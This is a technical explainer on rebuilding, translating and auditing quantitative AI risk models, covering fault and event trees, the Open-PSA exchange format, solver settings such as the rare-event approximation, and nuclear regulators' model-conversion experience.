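# Rebuilding and rerunning a quantitative AI risk model: exchange formats, software differences and outside audit

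## What a risk model contains and what it means to run it again

A quantitative risk model calculates how likely some harm is and, often, how large it would be. The analyst breaks the harm down into smaller events and assigns a probability to each, and a computer combines them. Nuclear engineers have worked this way for decades and call it probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) or probabilistic safety assessment (PSA). The practice is newer in artificial intelligence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version from the organisation SaferAI, using cyber attacks as the worked example. It combines the number of groups that attempt a type of attack, the number of attempts each group makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds at every stage, and the damage from a success. The result is a claim of the form "there is an X%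 chance of more than $Y of cyber damage a year".

A regulator could compare such a claim with a limit. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a second SaferAI paper, sketches an arrangement in which regulators require developers to build risk models, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with preset risk thresholds when they certify a system for deployment. A risk model is a set of files that only some programs can read, and two programs that can both read them may solve the model differently. Whether an auditor can reproduce the developer's number therefore depends on what is in the files, what is built into the program, and what the developer knows but has not written down.

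### Fault trees, event trees and a small example

A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, the top event, and works backwards to its causes. The analyst joins causes through gates. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, while an OR gate needs only one. The branches end in basic events, which the analyst does not break down further. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013), the analyst stops where the available failure data run out.

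One small invented model, the attack example, will do for most of the arithmetic to come. Harm occurs if (A and (B or C)) or D, where:

| Event | Meaning | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | A capable group attempts an attack this year | 0.6 |
| B | The group bypasses the AI model's safeguards | 0.5 |
| C | An unrestricted model serves the group as well | 0.4 |
| D | Another group succeeds without AI | 0.1 |

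The four events are independent, so whether one happens doesn't change the probability of the others. The numbers are round to make the arithmetic easy to follow by hand, and they are not estimates of a real risk. As a fault tree, the example has an OR gate at the top, whose inputs are D and an AND gate. The inputs to the AND gate are A and a second OR gate, which joins B and C.

A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event and contains no event that could be left out. The attack example has three: A with B, A with C, and D alone. A, B and C together would also cause the harm, but that combination is not minimal because either B or C could be removed. NRC gives an example with five pumps in two systems. The first system fails if any of its three pumps fails, and the second fails if either of its two pumps fails. The top event requires both systems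 to fail, so there are six minimal cut sets, each pairing one pump failure from each system.

Cut sets are useful to a reviewer because each briefly describes one way things can go wrong, and the reviewer can judge whether it makes sense. They are less useful for calculating the total probability of failure. A training course from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) describes them as an approximate solution to a fault tree. Cut sets can overlap. In some years A, B and C all happen, and a program that adds up the cut sets' probabilities counts those years twice.

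Unlike a fault tree, an event tree runs forwards from a starting event through successive safeguards, each of which works or fails. NRC uses a parachute jump as an example. The jumper lands safely if the main chute opens, or if it fails and the reserve opens. If both fail, the jumper is a casualty. Analysts often combine the two diagrams by attaching a fault tree to a branch of the event tree. In NRC's drawing, the fault tree for "reserve chute fails" includes a tangled chute and a broken rip cord as causes.

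The attack example only partly fits an event tree. The tree would start with the attempt, A, and branch on whether the safeguards hold. If they hold, it would branch again on whether an unrestricted model would work just as well. D does not follow from A, so it needs its own tree. The analyst then has to combine two trees whose bad outcomes can both occur in the same year.

### Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo sampling

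A Bayesian network is a graph of variables joined by arrows. A variable's parents are those with arrows pointing into it, and its conditional probability table gives its probabilities for every combination of the parents' states. To turn the attack example into a network, we draw arrows from A, B, C and D to a fifth variable, harm. The table for harm then has 16 rows, one for each combination of the four events. In 11 of them the probability of harm is 1 and in the other five it is 0, because in the fault tree the four events fully determine whether harm occurs.

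The analyst could make the network less rigid by changing a 1 in the table to 0.8, if a capable group with a suitable model still sometimes fails, or by drawing an arrow from C to B, if a group with an unrestricted model has less reason to attack anyone's safeguards. Murray and colleagues mention Bayesian networks as a way to capture events that depend on one another. However, each additional parent with two states doubles the size of the table, which adds more entries that could be mistyped.

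So far each input has had one value, and the calculation returns one number, a point estimate. In practice the analyst seldom knows the exact probability that the safeguards fail. Monte Carlo sampling replaces the single value of 0.5 with a distribution, say a range from 0.3 to 0.7 with 0.5 the most likely. The program draws a value for every uncertain input, solves the model and records the result, then repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of results. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a most likely value and a confidence interval for each input, fit distributions to the answers and sample from those.

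The same file can serve for both kinds of run. Open-PSA is a group that publishes a common file format for PRA models, and its *Stochastic Layer* is the part of the specification that deals with probabilities. Under its rules, an uncertain input returns a default value, typically its mean, in an ordinary run and a random draw in a Monte Carlo run. The mean and the most likely value differ in a lopsided distribution, so an auditor who enters the experts' most likely values can miss the developer's point estimate even though neither has made a mistake.

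### A setting that sits in the program

The solver, the part of a program that calculates results from a model, has its own settings, and some of them change the answer. For example, SCRAM, a command-line program for fault trees and event trees, lets the user choose MOCUS, ZBDD or BDD as the algorithm for finding cut sets. According to *scram::core::Settings*, a page in OpenPRA's documentation for programmers, MOCUS and ZBDD runs use the "rare-event approximation" by default, whereas BDD runs calculate the probability exactly. The rare-event approximation adds the probabilities of the cut sets without correcting for their overlap.

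How much this matters depends on the inputs. Suppose a harm has two independent causes, either of which is enough. If each has a probability of 0.001, addition gives 0.002 and the exact answer is 0.001999, a negligible difference. If each has a probability of 0.5, addition gives 1, which means certainty, but the exact answer is 0.75. The approximation is suited to rare events, such as failures of well-maintained pumps. The events in the attack example are far from rare, so the methods' results differ noticeably.

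The model is identical in both runs. The user may have meant only to choose an algorithm for the cut sets, and may not know that this also changed the formula. OpenPRA warns that some settings have side effects on others and that the order in which the user makes them matters. According to Debian's *SCRAM*, the program's manual page in the Debian version of Linux, the user gives the settings on the command line, next to the names of the model files, or keeps them in a separate configuration file. The options it lists include the length of time the system has to work and the cut-off, which is the probability below which the solver discards cut sets to reduce computation. An auditor who receives only the model files has to guess all of these settings.

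### Four ways to check a model

An auditor can repeat a risk calculation at four levels. In a **rerun**, the auditor runs the developer's files in the developer's software. In a **requantification**, the auditor solves the developer's model with a different solver. In a **rebuild**, the auditor reconstructs the model from its written description and then solves it. A **separate model** is the auditor's own model of the same risk, with its own structure and assumptions. These are working labels, and others may divide the levels differently, but each level exposes different errors.

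| Check | Typing mistakes | Solver faults | Undocumented choices | Wrong assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Only in copying out the result | No | Only where something is missing from the files | No |
| Requantification | No | Yes, unless both solvers share the fault | Those stored in the program | No |
| Rebuild | Where files and description differ | Only with a different solver | Yes | Seldom |
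| Separate model | Only by chance | Only by chance | Only by chance | Yes, unless both teams share them |

Suppose that the developer of the attack example meant to enter 0.5 for B but typed 0.05. A rerun would reproduce the developer's result to the last decimal, including the effects of that mistake and of any fault in the solver. Matching results show that somebody repeated the calculation, but they are not evidence that the model is right. A rerun is still worth an afternoon's work because it fails if a file is missing, if the published figure came from an earlier version of the model, or if somebody miscopied the result into the report. A developer whose model fails a rerun should not quote its results. With Monte Carlo sampling, the auditor also needs the seed, the number from which the program starts its sequence of random draws. Without it, the result will differ slightly from the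 original even if the auditor does everything else correctly.

Requantification won't catch the mistyped 0.05 either, since the second solver reads the same wrong value. It can catch a fault in the first solver, or a hidden setting like the one in SCRAM. Open-PSA gives this as a reason for having a common format: if several solvers can quantify the same model, its users have a stronger assurance of quality. The group also says that modellers rely on so many features specific to their own software that nobody can simply take a model from one program and solve it in another. The auditor therefore needs a translator, a program that converts the files, which can introduce errors of its own.

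If the two numbers differ, both solvers may still be correct. Open-PSA calls for a format so unambiguous that no two correct programs can interpret a model differently, but accepts that their results may still differ if they use different calculation methods. Matching numbers can also be wrong. Two solvers that both add up cut-set probabilities will give the same result for the attack example, and that result will be too high.

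A rebuild catches the typing mistake, provided the written description has the correct 0.5. It is also the best test of the description. If the text reads "safeguards fail half the time", the auditor has to decide whether that means half of all attempts or half of all years, which are very different for a group that tries twenty times a year. Whenever the auditor has to make such a decision, the developer made a choice without writing it down. A rebuild also exposes small errors. NRC's pump example includes a list of all the combinations that would cause the failure, minimal or not. The list has 20 entries, but anyone who works it out afresh gets 21, because it omits the combination of the first pump and both pumps of the second system. The error is harmless because that combination is not minimal, but someone could reread the list many times without noticing it.

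A rebuild mostly does not test the developer's assumptions about the world, because the auditor adopts them along with the description. If the auditor also changes software, a difference in results may come from either the description or the solver. It takes less work to requantify the model first, to find out whether the solver affects the results, and then rebuild it.

Detecting wrong assumptions requires a separate model, and independence is the obvious assumption to check. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a model that treats each phishing attempt as an independent, identical trial. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the model underestimates the chance that an attempt eventually succeeds. Rerunning or requantifying the model would not reveal this error, and a rebuild would copy the assumption from the model's description. An auditor who builds a model from scratch may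 well not make the same assumption, or may find a route to the harm that the developer left out.

Two separate models of the same risk will almost never give the same number, and an auditor cannot tell from the difference alone where to look. A mistyped input, a solver setting and a disagreement about how attackers behave can all contribute to it. Nuclear power has decades of records on how often pumps fail, but Murray and colleagues note that there are few data on harms directly linked to the use of AI systems, which makes it hard to validate an AI risk model against events. The two models can also agree closely and share the same error if both teams took their estimates from the same few experts.

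## What the Open-PSA format records

To requantify a fault tree, an auditor needs the developer's model in a form that a second program can read, which the Open-PSA Model Exchange Format is meant to provide. Designing the format was the Open-PSA Initiative's first objective, according to *Validation of the Open PSA Model Exchange Format*, a proposal for testing it. The Institut pour la Maîtrise des Risques, a French body, sponsored the work, and more than ten European and American organisations gave money and technical support. The initiative dates its copyright from 2007. Antoine Rauzy and Steven Epstein edited draft 2.0d of April 2008, which Rauzy (2012) refers to in *XFTA*, the manual for a fault tree program. The current text is the online edition 2.0, *The Open-PSA Model Exchange Format* (Open-PSA Initiative, 2017).

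The Open-PSA Initiative's *Introduction* to the format lists five requirements. Soundness means that every construct has one clear meaning. Completeness means that the format covers all aspects of a model, references to outside documents, and the format of the results. Clarity means that the constructs match what the modeller had in mind. A FORTRAN program, for example, could represent any risk model but would be little help to a reviewer. Generality means that a translator can convert existing models largely automatically, whatever tool they come from. Extensibility means that developers can add their own constructs if they mark them clearly and publish what they mean.

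A format general enough to accept every existing model must also accept the workarounds modellers have used for the limits of their software. Some of those workarounds have no agreed meaning, so making the format more general can make it less sound.

The format uses XML, which encloses each piece of data in named tags. The initiative chose XML because tags can label each element with its formal role, such as "basic event", and because programmers can read the files with free software instead of writing their own. The initiative also considers it an advantage that a program can easily ignore the parts of a file it does not handle. This is a danger for an auditor, because a program that ignores part of a model may still return a number.

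The specification sorts a model's contents into four layers and adds a fifth for results. The layers group elements by meaning, and a single file can contain elements from several layers.

### The attack example in XML

The fault tree layer contains the logic. The Open-PSA Initiative's *Fault Tree Layer* treats a fault tree as a set of equations, each with a gate on the left and a logical formula on the right. The attack example needs three:

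```xml
<?xml version="1.0"?>
<opsa-mef>
  <define-fault-tree name="attack">
    <define-gate name="harm">
      <or>
        <gate name="ai-route"/>
        <basic-event name="D"/>
      </or>
    </define-gate>
    <define-gate name="ai-route">
      <and>
        <basic-event name="A"/>
        <gate name="usable-model"/>
      </and>
    </define-gate>
    <define-gate name="usable-model">
      <or>
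        <basic-event name="B"/>
        <basic-event name="C"/>
      </or>
    </define-gate>
    <define-basic-event name="A">
      <label>A capable group attempts an attack this year</label>
      <float value="0.6"/>
    </define-basic-event>
    <define-basic-event name="B"><float value="0.5"/></define-basic-event>
    <define-basic-event name="C"><float value="0.4"/></define-basic-event>
    <define-basic-event name="D"><float value="0.1"/></define-basic-event>
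  </define-fault-tree>
</opsa-mef>
```

The first line identifies the file as XML, and `opsa-mef` encloses the whole model. `define-fault-tree` groups the definitions under one name. Each `define-gate` is one equation, in which `or` or `and` gives the type of gate and the lines inside that tag list the gate's inputs. A tag that begins with `define-` creates an element, while the shorter form, such as `<gate name="ai-route"/>`, refers to an element defined elsewhere. Each `define-basic-event` creates a basic event, and the `float` tag inside it holds a decimal number, here the event's probability. The `label` tag holds a comment for human readers. Solving the model exactly gives a probability of harm of 0.478.

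An auditor learns from this layer which events the developer considered and which combinations of them cause harm. Nothing in the file marks "harm" as the top event. The format defines a top event as any gate that no other gate uses, and a file may contain several, so the auditor has to know which one the published figure refers to.

A program can check the file against the format's schema, which is its formal grammar. According to its manual page, SCRAM has an option to validate input files without analysing them. A file can pass this check even if a gate depends on itself, so finding such loops requires a separate check. A file can also pass with two definitions of the same element. In that case a program should warn the user and keep the last definition, but XFTA stops with an error unless the user switches the check off. One example in Rauzy's manual mistakenly defines a gate called DeleteTerm1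 twice and never defines DeleteTerm2, which it also uses.

House events, which are switches that the analyst sets to true or false, are also worth checking because they are false by default. If the developer of the attack example had combined C with a house event for "unrestricted models exist" and forgotten to set it, C would have dropped out of the calculation and the probability of harm would have fallen from 0.478 to 0.37.

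The initiative recommends avoiding spaces, full stops and slashes in names, and it warns that some old tools do not distinguish capital from lowercase letters. Such a tool would treat an event named "A" and a gate named "a" as having the same name.

### Uncertain inputs that two events share

The stochastic layer holds the probabilities, the distributions behind them and the parameters on which they depend. Suppose that B and C both depend on how skilled the attackers are. The developer could replace the two fixed probabilities with expressions that use one uncertain parameter:

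```xml
<define-parameter name="skill">
  <uniform-deviate>
    <float value="0.3"/>
    <float value="0.7"/>
  </uniform-deviate>
</define-parameter>
<define-basic-event name="B">
  <parameter name="skill"/>
</define-basic-event>
<define-basic-event name="C">
  <mul>
    <float value="0.8"/>
    <parameter name="skill"/>
  </mul>
</define-basic-event>
```

The `uniform-deviate` tag makes every value in a range equally likely, here from 0.3 to 0.7. B takes the value of skill, and C takes 0.8 times that value (`mul` stands for multiplication). With skill at its mean of 0.5, B and C keep their probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and the point estimate is still 0.478. In a Monte Carlo run, the program draws a new value of skill in each round and uses it for both events. Rauzy stresses that this model differs from one in which each event has its own draw from the same range. Separate draws will almost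 never give the two events the same value.

A translator could lose the link by copying the distribution into each event, perhaps because the receiving program does not support shared parameters. High draws for B would then sometimes coincide with low draws for C and partly cancel out. The standard deviation of the result would fall from about 0.063 to 0.045, making the developer appear more certain. An auditor who compared only the point estimates would not notice, because both models give 0.478.

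When both events have to happen, losing the link also changes the mean. Suppose harm requires two safeguards to fail, and each safeguard's failure probability is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19. If the two probabilities are drawn separately, the mean probability of harm is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. If they share one draw, it is the average of 0.01² and 0.19², or 0.0181. A translation that breaks the link would cut the calculated risk by almost half.

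The same layer can cause errors when distributions are translated, because Open-PSA identifies a distribution's arguments by their order and has no tags to name them. An analyst can define a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high values, with three numbers: the mean, the error factor (the ratio of a high percentile to the median) and the confidence level. In the specification's example, a mean of 0.001 and an error factor of 3 at 95% confidence give a median of 0.0008 and a 95th percentile of 0.0024. If the analyst gives only two numbers, they are the mean and standard deviation of the variable's logarithm. OpenPRA's *LognormalDeviate* documents both forms in SCRAM's code. If a translator leaves out the confidence level, the receiving program will read 0.001 and 3 as the logarithm's mean and standard deviation, and the distribution will have a mean of about 90.

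That mistake is big enough to notice. Swapping the two arguments of a gamma distribution is harder to spot, because the mean is their product, so the point estimate stays the same and only the spread changes.

The stochastic layer also lets a model call an outside routine, for example to calculate how a fire spreads. Part of the model then lies outside the file, so the auditor needs the routine too. According to Debian, SCRAM loads external libraries only if the user chooses an option marked "unsafe". An auditor would be right to hesitate before running a developer's code.

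### Common causes and rules about cut sets

The meta-logical layer holds constructs that ordinary fault tree logic does not handle easily. The most important are common cause groups, which list basic events that are not independent. The Open-PSA Initiative's *Meta-Logical Layer* describes four ways to model the dependence. In all four, the program replaces each event with an OR gate over new, independent events, some of which affect several components at once.

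One example has four pumps and the factors 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. If one pump fails, the chance that a second fails with it is 0.10. If two fail, the chance of a third is 0.20, and if three fail, the chance of the fourth is 0.30. The probability that all four fail together is the product of these factors, 0.006, times the failure probability of a single pump. If a single pump fails with probability 0.01, all four fail together with probability 6 in 100,000. A program that ignored the group would treat the pumps as independent and calculate a probability of 1 in 100 million.

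An auditor can see from the common cause groups where the developer has allowed for dependence between failures. If a model has no such groups and no shared gates or events, the developer has assumed that all the safeguards fail independently, whether or not that assumption appears in the written description.

Delete terms are harder to transfer. A delete term lists events that cannot happen together, such as maintenance on two pumps when only one may be out of service at a time. The specification describes three ways of handling delete terms. Suppose that the developer of the attack example declares B and C mutually exclusive. Even with exact arithmetic, each treatment gives a different result:

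| Treatment of the delete term | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| Discard minimal cut sets that contain both B and C | 0.478 |
| Add a condition to the top event that B and C do not both occur | 0.35 |
| Replace B with "B without C", and C with "C without B" | 0.37 |

The first treatment changes nothing, because none of the three minimal cut sets contains both B and C. The second counts every year with both B and C as harmless, including years in which D causes harm. The third still counts the harm from D in those years. If the developer means that B happens in 50% of years, C happens in 40%, and the two never happen in the same year, the correct answer is 0.586, and none of the treatments gives it. The four figures would be almost equal if the probabilities were one in a thousand, so the choice of treatment may matter little for well-maintained pumps, but it matters a great deal for an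 AI risk model with probabilities near one half.

A recovery rule represents an action that people take in a particular emergency. In the specification's example, a valve is broken, the pressure in a pipe is too high and the operators respond. The rule can be read as telling the program either to add the event "the response fails" to every cut set that contains the broken valve and the high pressure, or to replace those two events with the new one. If the valve breaks with probability 0.01, the pressure is too high with probability 0.02 and the response fails with probability 0.1, the first reading gives 0.00002 and the second gives 0.1. Under the second reading, the modeller would have to enter the probability of the whole combination for the new event, so a translator that confuses the two readings would be wrong by a factor of 5,000.

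The format represents both kinds of rule with one construct, the substitution, which states which cut sets the rule applies to, which events to remove from them and what to add. This makes clear how the developer intended a recovery rule to be read, but leaves a delete term ambiguous. The specification defines a substitution as an operation on minimal cut sets, the first treatment in the table, but always allows a program to treat one that removes no events as a condition on the whole model, the second treatment. In the attack example, one program could return 0.478 and another 0.35 while both followed the specification.

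### Why the specification treats an event tree as a program

According to the Open-PSA Initiative's *Event Tree Layer*, fault trees and probability distributions have generally agreed interpretations, but event trees do not. One reason is the success branch, usually the upper one, which means that a safeguard worked. A path that takes this branch should include the condition that the safeguard did not fail, but some tools let modellers ignore success branches, and modellers do this to simplify their models.

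The part of the attack example that begins with A shows what this does to the result. In the format, its branches look like this:

```xml
<fork functional-event="safeguards">
  <path state="success">
    <collect-formula><not><basic-event name="B"/></not></collect-formula>
    <fork functional-event="other-model">
      <path state="success">
        <collect-formula><not><basic-event name="C"/></not></collect-formula>
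        <sequence name="no-harm"/>
      </path>
      <path state="failure">
        <collect-formula><basic-event name="C"/></collect-formula>
        <sequence name="harm-by-other-model"/>
      </path>
    </fork>
  </path>
  <path state="failure">
    <collect-formula><basic-event name="B"/></collect-formula>
    <sequence name="harm-by-bypass"/>
  </path>
</fork>
```

A `fork` is a point where the tree branches, each `path` is one branch, and `sequence` names the outcome at its end. The `collect-formula` instruction adds a condition to the path. The two harmful sequences have probabilities of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12 and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which add up to 0.42. If the program ignored the first success branch, the first of these sequences would no longer require the safeguards to hold. Its probability would be 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the total would be 0.54. The drawing of the tree would look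 the same in both cases. The format records the difference in the line that contains `not`, but the translator has to know how the original tool treated the branch to write that line correctly.

Other instructions change the model. `set-house-event` turns a switch on or off, and `set-parameter` changes a number. Instructions apply from left to right along each path, and by default a change affects everything after it on that path. An `if` instruction can make a change depend on what started the accident and which safeguards have already failed. In one example, two failure rates are 0.001 if the accident began with event I1 and safeguard G failed, but 0.002 otherwise. The same fault tree can therefore have different probabilities at different points in the event tree. The initiative concludes that an event tree is a kind of graphical programming language. Running this program produces a logical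 formula for each sequence.

A translator can convert a plain fault tree gate by gate, because each gate means the same thing wherever it appears. To convert an event tree, it has to reproduce the order and effects of the tree's instructions in a tool that may have no equivalent for them. It could instead run the instructions and pass on only the resulting formulas. That might preserve the numerical result, but the auditor would no longer see which safeguards the developer considered, in what order, or where an assumption changed.

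Mistakes are easy to make here. The chapter's first example gives a formula for each of six sequences, and the fifth formula requires F both to occur and not to occur. Its last term should be "not H". Anyone who encoded the formula as printed would give that sequence a probability of zero.

### What the report layer leaves open

The report layer should record how the developer obtained the published number. The Open-PSA Initiative's *Report Layer* provides a checklist that includes the software and its version, the calculation method, the approximations, the cut-offs, the treatment of success branches, and whether the program applied delete terms or recovery rules. If a developer filled in the whole list, an auditor would have to guess much less about settings. The checklist also includes the numbers of gates and basic events, which an auditor can use to check quickly whether a file has arrived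 complete. The attack example has three gates and four basic events.

However, this is only a checklist. The initiative considers it almost impossible, and probably undesirable, to standardise the layer fully, because tools differ so much. The formal grammar for results covers cut sets, statistical summaries and curves. A developer can leave out the cut-off and still produce a valid file. The summary of a Monte Carlo run has fields for the mean, the standard deviation and the percentiles, but no dedicated field for the seed or the number of draws, so the auditor has to ask for both.

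### How far the soundness claim holds

The soundness claim is that correct programs may differ in their results but not in how they interpret a model. The claim holds for the attack example as encoded above. An exact solver returns 0.478, while XFTA adds up the probabilities of the minimal cut sets and returns 0.64, but both interpret the file correctly. The specification leaves the method, the approximation and the cut-off to the solver.

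The Open-PSA format also leaves out the mission time, the period over which a component has to work. A model can refer to the mission time without giving it a value. If a pump fails at a rate of 0.001 per hour, its probability of failure over 24 hours is about 0.024. In XFTA the default mission time is zero, so a user who forgets to set it gets a failure probability of zero for the same pump.

Delete terms are an exception to the claim, since the specification allows two interpretations of them. NAND gates, which are true unless all their inputs are true, are another. The specification defines NAND for two inputs only, because it mistakenly treats NAND as associative, meaning that the grouping of the inputs makes no difference. With three independent inputs that each have a probability of 0.5, "not all three" has a probability of 0.875, but applying NAND to the first two inputs, and then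 to the result and the third, gives 0.625. The schema allows three inputs, and the text leaves unclear which answer is right. NOR gates have the same problem. This should seldom matter in practice, because Rauzy reports that most if not all fault trees use only AND, OR, NOT and "at least k of n" gates.

The claim is therefore reliable for fault trees that are built from those gates and use fixed probabilities or carefully written distributions. It fails for delete terms, and its reliability for event trees depends on whether the translator understood the original tool. A developer who wants an outsider to reproduce a result would do well to avoid delete terms and put the exclusion into the logic of the tree.

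### Support in SCRAM and XFTA

SCRAM and XFTA both read the format, but they support different parts of it. The details for XFTA come from Rauzy's manual for version 1.1, and those for SCRAM come from its SourceForge feature list, its GitHub project description and its Debian manual page.

| Part of the format | XFTA 1.1 (2012) | SCRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | Yes, one at a time | Yes |
| Distributions and parameters | Yes | Yes, with external libraries off by default |
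| Common cause groups | Yes, all four models | Yes |
| Delete terms and recovery rules | No dedicated construct | Yes, as substitutions |
| Event trees | No | Yes |
| Reports | Its own text files | Files based on the format |

A "yes" for SCRAM means that its developers list the feature, though some of its constructs may not work. The GitHub description refers users to a separate page for the current state of support. An auditor should check each construct that a model uses.

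The table shows that XFTA cannot read a SCRAM user's event trees. One contributor to *Newcomer understanding the context of different models*, a discussion in SCRAM's user group, is therefore too optimistic in promising that any tool that uses the format will be compatible with SCRAM. Small differences in syntax can also stop a file from loading, though they are easy to correct by hand. Rauzy recommends `open-psa` as the outermost tag, although XFTA also accepts `opsa-mef`, which the examples in the 2017 edition use. His manual uses `mission-time` for the mission time, while the 2017 schema uses `system-mission-time`.

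XFTA users can imitate a delete term by adding a new top event, defined as the old one AND NOT the forbidden combination. However, XFTA calculates from minimal cut sets, and by the manual's definition the attack example would keep the same three minimal cut sets. The result would still be 0.64, as if the developer had not declared B and C exclusive, even though the new top event resembles the second treatment in the table of delete terms.

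### Whether anyone still maintains the specification

The Open-PSA Initiative last updated the online edition on 4 October 2017. It still contains the errors in the NAND definition and the event tree formula, and it describes some parts as preliminary, including the distribution for periodically tested components. The specification appears dormant, so there is no obvious person or group to decide between two readings of an unclear passage.

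The format remains in use. *PSA Activities with ANDROMEDA* (Hibti, Vermuse and colleagues, 2024) describes ten years of experience at the French electricity company EDF with a program that grew out of the Open-PSA work. The program, which EDF uses alongside the commercial software RiskSpectrum, can compare two versions of a model, even if one came from other software, and can check a model's structure before anyone calculates with it. An auditor would want both functions after a translation. The comparison takes skill, however, because it can quickly overwhelm users with differences, many of them only changed time stamps.

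North Carolina State University says one of its groups is developing a program that writes fault trees for supply chains in the Open-PSA format and solves them with SCRAM. Ansys' *Exchange with 3rd Party FTA Tools* describes the Open-PSA export in its commercial program medini analyze as experimental, and users have to switch it on in the preferences.

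## How nuclear regulators check models built in other software

Nuclear regulators have faced the auditor's problem for decades, because they often use different software from the companies they supervise. In the United States, most plant operators use CAFTA, which EPRI maintains, while the NRC uses SAPHIRE, which Idaho National Laboratory develops for it (Aras and Diaconeasa 2025, *Enhancement Assessment Framework for Probabilistic Risk Assessment Tools*). RiskSpectrum is common elsewhere. In *Validation Project for the Open-PSA Model Exchange using RiskSpectrum and CAFTA*, Epstein, Reinhart and Rauzy reported that it had about 400 customers and was the most widely used program of its kind. Japan uses both RiskSpectrum and CAFTA, and its regulator wants operators to support their results by comparing them with those from other programs (Trull, Tanaka and Komori 2024, *Automated PSA Platform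 Conversion*).

A regulator can check an operator's result by translating the operator's model into its own software and solving it there, which is called requantification. It can also keep a separate model of the same plant and compare the answers.

### The Brunsbüttel trial

In about 2009 the Open-PSA Initiative tried out its format on a model of the Brunsbüttel nuclear power plant in Germany. It was a Level 1 model, which calculates the core damage frequency, or the average number of accidents a year that would severely damage the reactor core.

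Relcon Scandpower, which made RiskSpectrum, wrote a translator that exported the model to the Open-PSA format and imported it back. The project also produced a set of small benchmark models and translators to and from CAFTA. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre in Ispra, Italy, checked the work in its own program, ASTRA.

The ASTRA check matters because a round trip can hide mistakes. For example, the export program might write the mean and the error factor of a distribution in the wrong order, and the import program, written by the same company, might read them in that same wrong order. The model would return to RiskSpectrum intact, but the file in between would be wrong, and any other program that read it would calculate something different. To find such a mistake, someone has to open the file in another developer's software.

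Epstein and colleagues call the results completely successful. They also say the project had achieved about 85% of its fundamental goal, which was for every program to interpret an exchanged model the same way. They don't define the percentage, which could be the share of constructs that survived the transfer, the share of the model that did, or just an impression of progress. They also don't give the plant's core damage frequency before and after the transfer, the figures an auditor would most want.

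The people reporting this success had also promoted the format. Epstein and Rauzy edited it, and the Joint Research Centre's staff are listed as project participants, so even the outside check came from within the project. The trial is decent evidence that the format can hold a full plant model and that a translator can read it back, but it didn't measure how accurate the translation was. Epstein and colleagues describe the process as a proof of concept and expected keeping the format up to date to be part of the remaining challenge. They were right, since the format was last updated in 2017.

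### Conversions since 2023

Trull and colleagues, who work for an American engineering firm and Toshiba, describe a translation in much more detail. They moved an operator's model to CAFTA from a program they do not name. The original program suits a large event tree, which shows many systems as separate branches, with small fault trees, whereas CAFTA suits a small event tree with large fault trees. Logic that was in the branches therefore has to move into the gates of the fault trees.

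The team converted the fault trees with macros, small programs that run inside Microsoft Excel. These macros split up the text in which the old program stored its logic, identified each gate and basic event, and wrote them in a format CAFTA could import. Other macros converted the failure data. The team converted the event trees by hand because there were few of them. It also rebuilt by hand most of the top logic, the gates that join the fault trees into accident sequences.

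The team checked the macros by converting several fault trees manually and comparing the two versions. The finished CAFTA model reproduced the available results exactly, but Trull and colleagues acknowledge that the original model was relatively simple by American standards and came with few results to compare. Comparing only a few totals could miss errors in sequences that contribute little to them. Trull and colleagues add that analysts usually accept a conversion if the match is better than 90–95% and they can justify the known differences.

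A conversion normally takes about a month for the bulk of the files and another one to three months for restructuring and troubleshooting. The macros took two to three weeks to write, and the top logic took another week. The team can now repeat the whole conversion within days. This helps an auditor because developers revise their models, and a manual translation is out of date after the first revision.

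Other work has focused on SAPHIRE. The conference programme of *International Probabilistic Safety Assessment and Analysis (PSA 2023)* (2023) includes a case study by Mostafa Hamza and colleagues on exchanging models between SAPHIRE and CAFTA, the combination that matters most in the United States. In June 2025 Aras, Diaconeasa and colleagues presented a converter from SAPHIRE to the Open-PSA format, according to the American Nuclear Society. Two of the authors work at Idaho National Laboratory, which is reassuring because whoever writes a converter has to understand what SAPHIRE does with a model as well as how it stores it.

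South Africa's National Nuclear Regulator is working on converting RiskSpectrum models to SAPHIRE. In *A Study on Model Exchange Between RiskSpectrum and SAPHIRE PSA codes*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, Thabethe and Nevhorwa aim to convert complete models. They say that most tools still use proprietary formats despite the Open-PSA work, and that few solutions exist for this conversion.

### The worst grade on a four-level scale

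In August 2025, two months after the converter's presentation, Aras and Diaconeasa published their preprint, which proposes a way to grade risk assessment software. Grade 4 means the greatest need for improvement. For model exchange, the grades mean roughly the following:

| Grade | What users can exchange | How well tested |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Nothing | – |
| 3 | Fault trees with AND and OR gates | With one solver |
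| 2 | Real plant models with event trees and "at least k of n" gates | With at least two solvers and some peer review |
| 1 | The same, with common cause failures and automatic transfer of data | With at least two solvers and independent peer review |

Aras and Diaconeasa applied the scale to SCRAM and to SAPHSOLVE, the solver in SAPHIRE. They gave both a 4 for model exchange because they considered a framework for exchange between various tools not currently feasible.

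Aras and Diaconeasa are judging whether a general, documented and tested method exists. Their low grade is too harsh if read literally, since Trull and colleagues had moved a working model with event trees the year before and the Brunsbüttel translators date from about 2009. But each of those projects dealt with one model or one pair of programs, and the macros would need rewriting for a model with a different structure. Aras and Diaconeasa had just helped to write a converter themselves, so they are unlikely to have overlooked recent work. Still, the grade is the opinion of two researchers in a preprint without peer review, and they did not test it by translating a set of models and counting the failures.

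An auditor should therefore expect to be able to translate a model with some weeks of skilled work, but not to find a program that does it automatically.

### Constructs that do not transfer

Exporting a model from the program it was built in is usually easier than using the exported files elsewhere, because the files contain instructions that only the original program can interpret. SAPHIRE can export a model as text files in an open format called MAR-D. *Systems Analysis Programs for Hands-on Integrated Reliability Evaluations (SAPHIRE)* (Kvarfordt, Wood and Smith, 2008) describes the format and suggests exporting the files so that an independent party can review them. RiskSpectrum has a scripting tool that imports and exports data.

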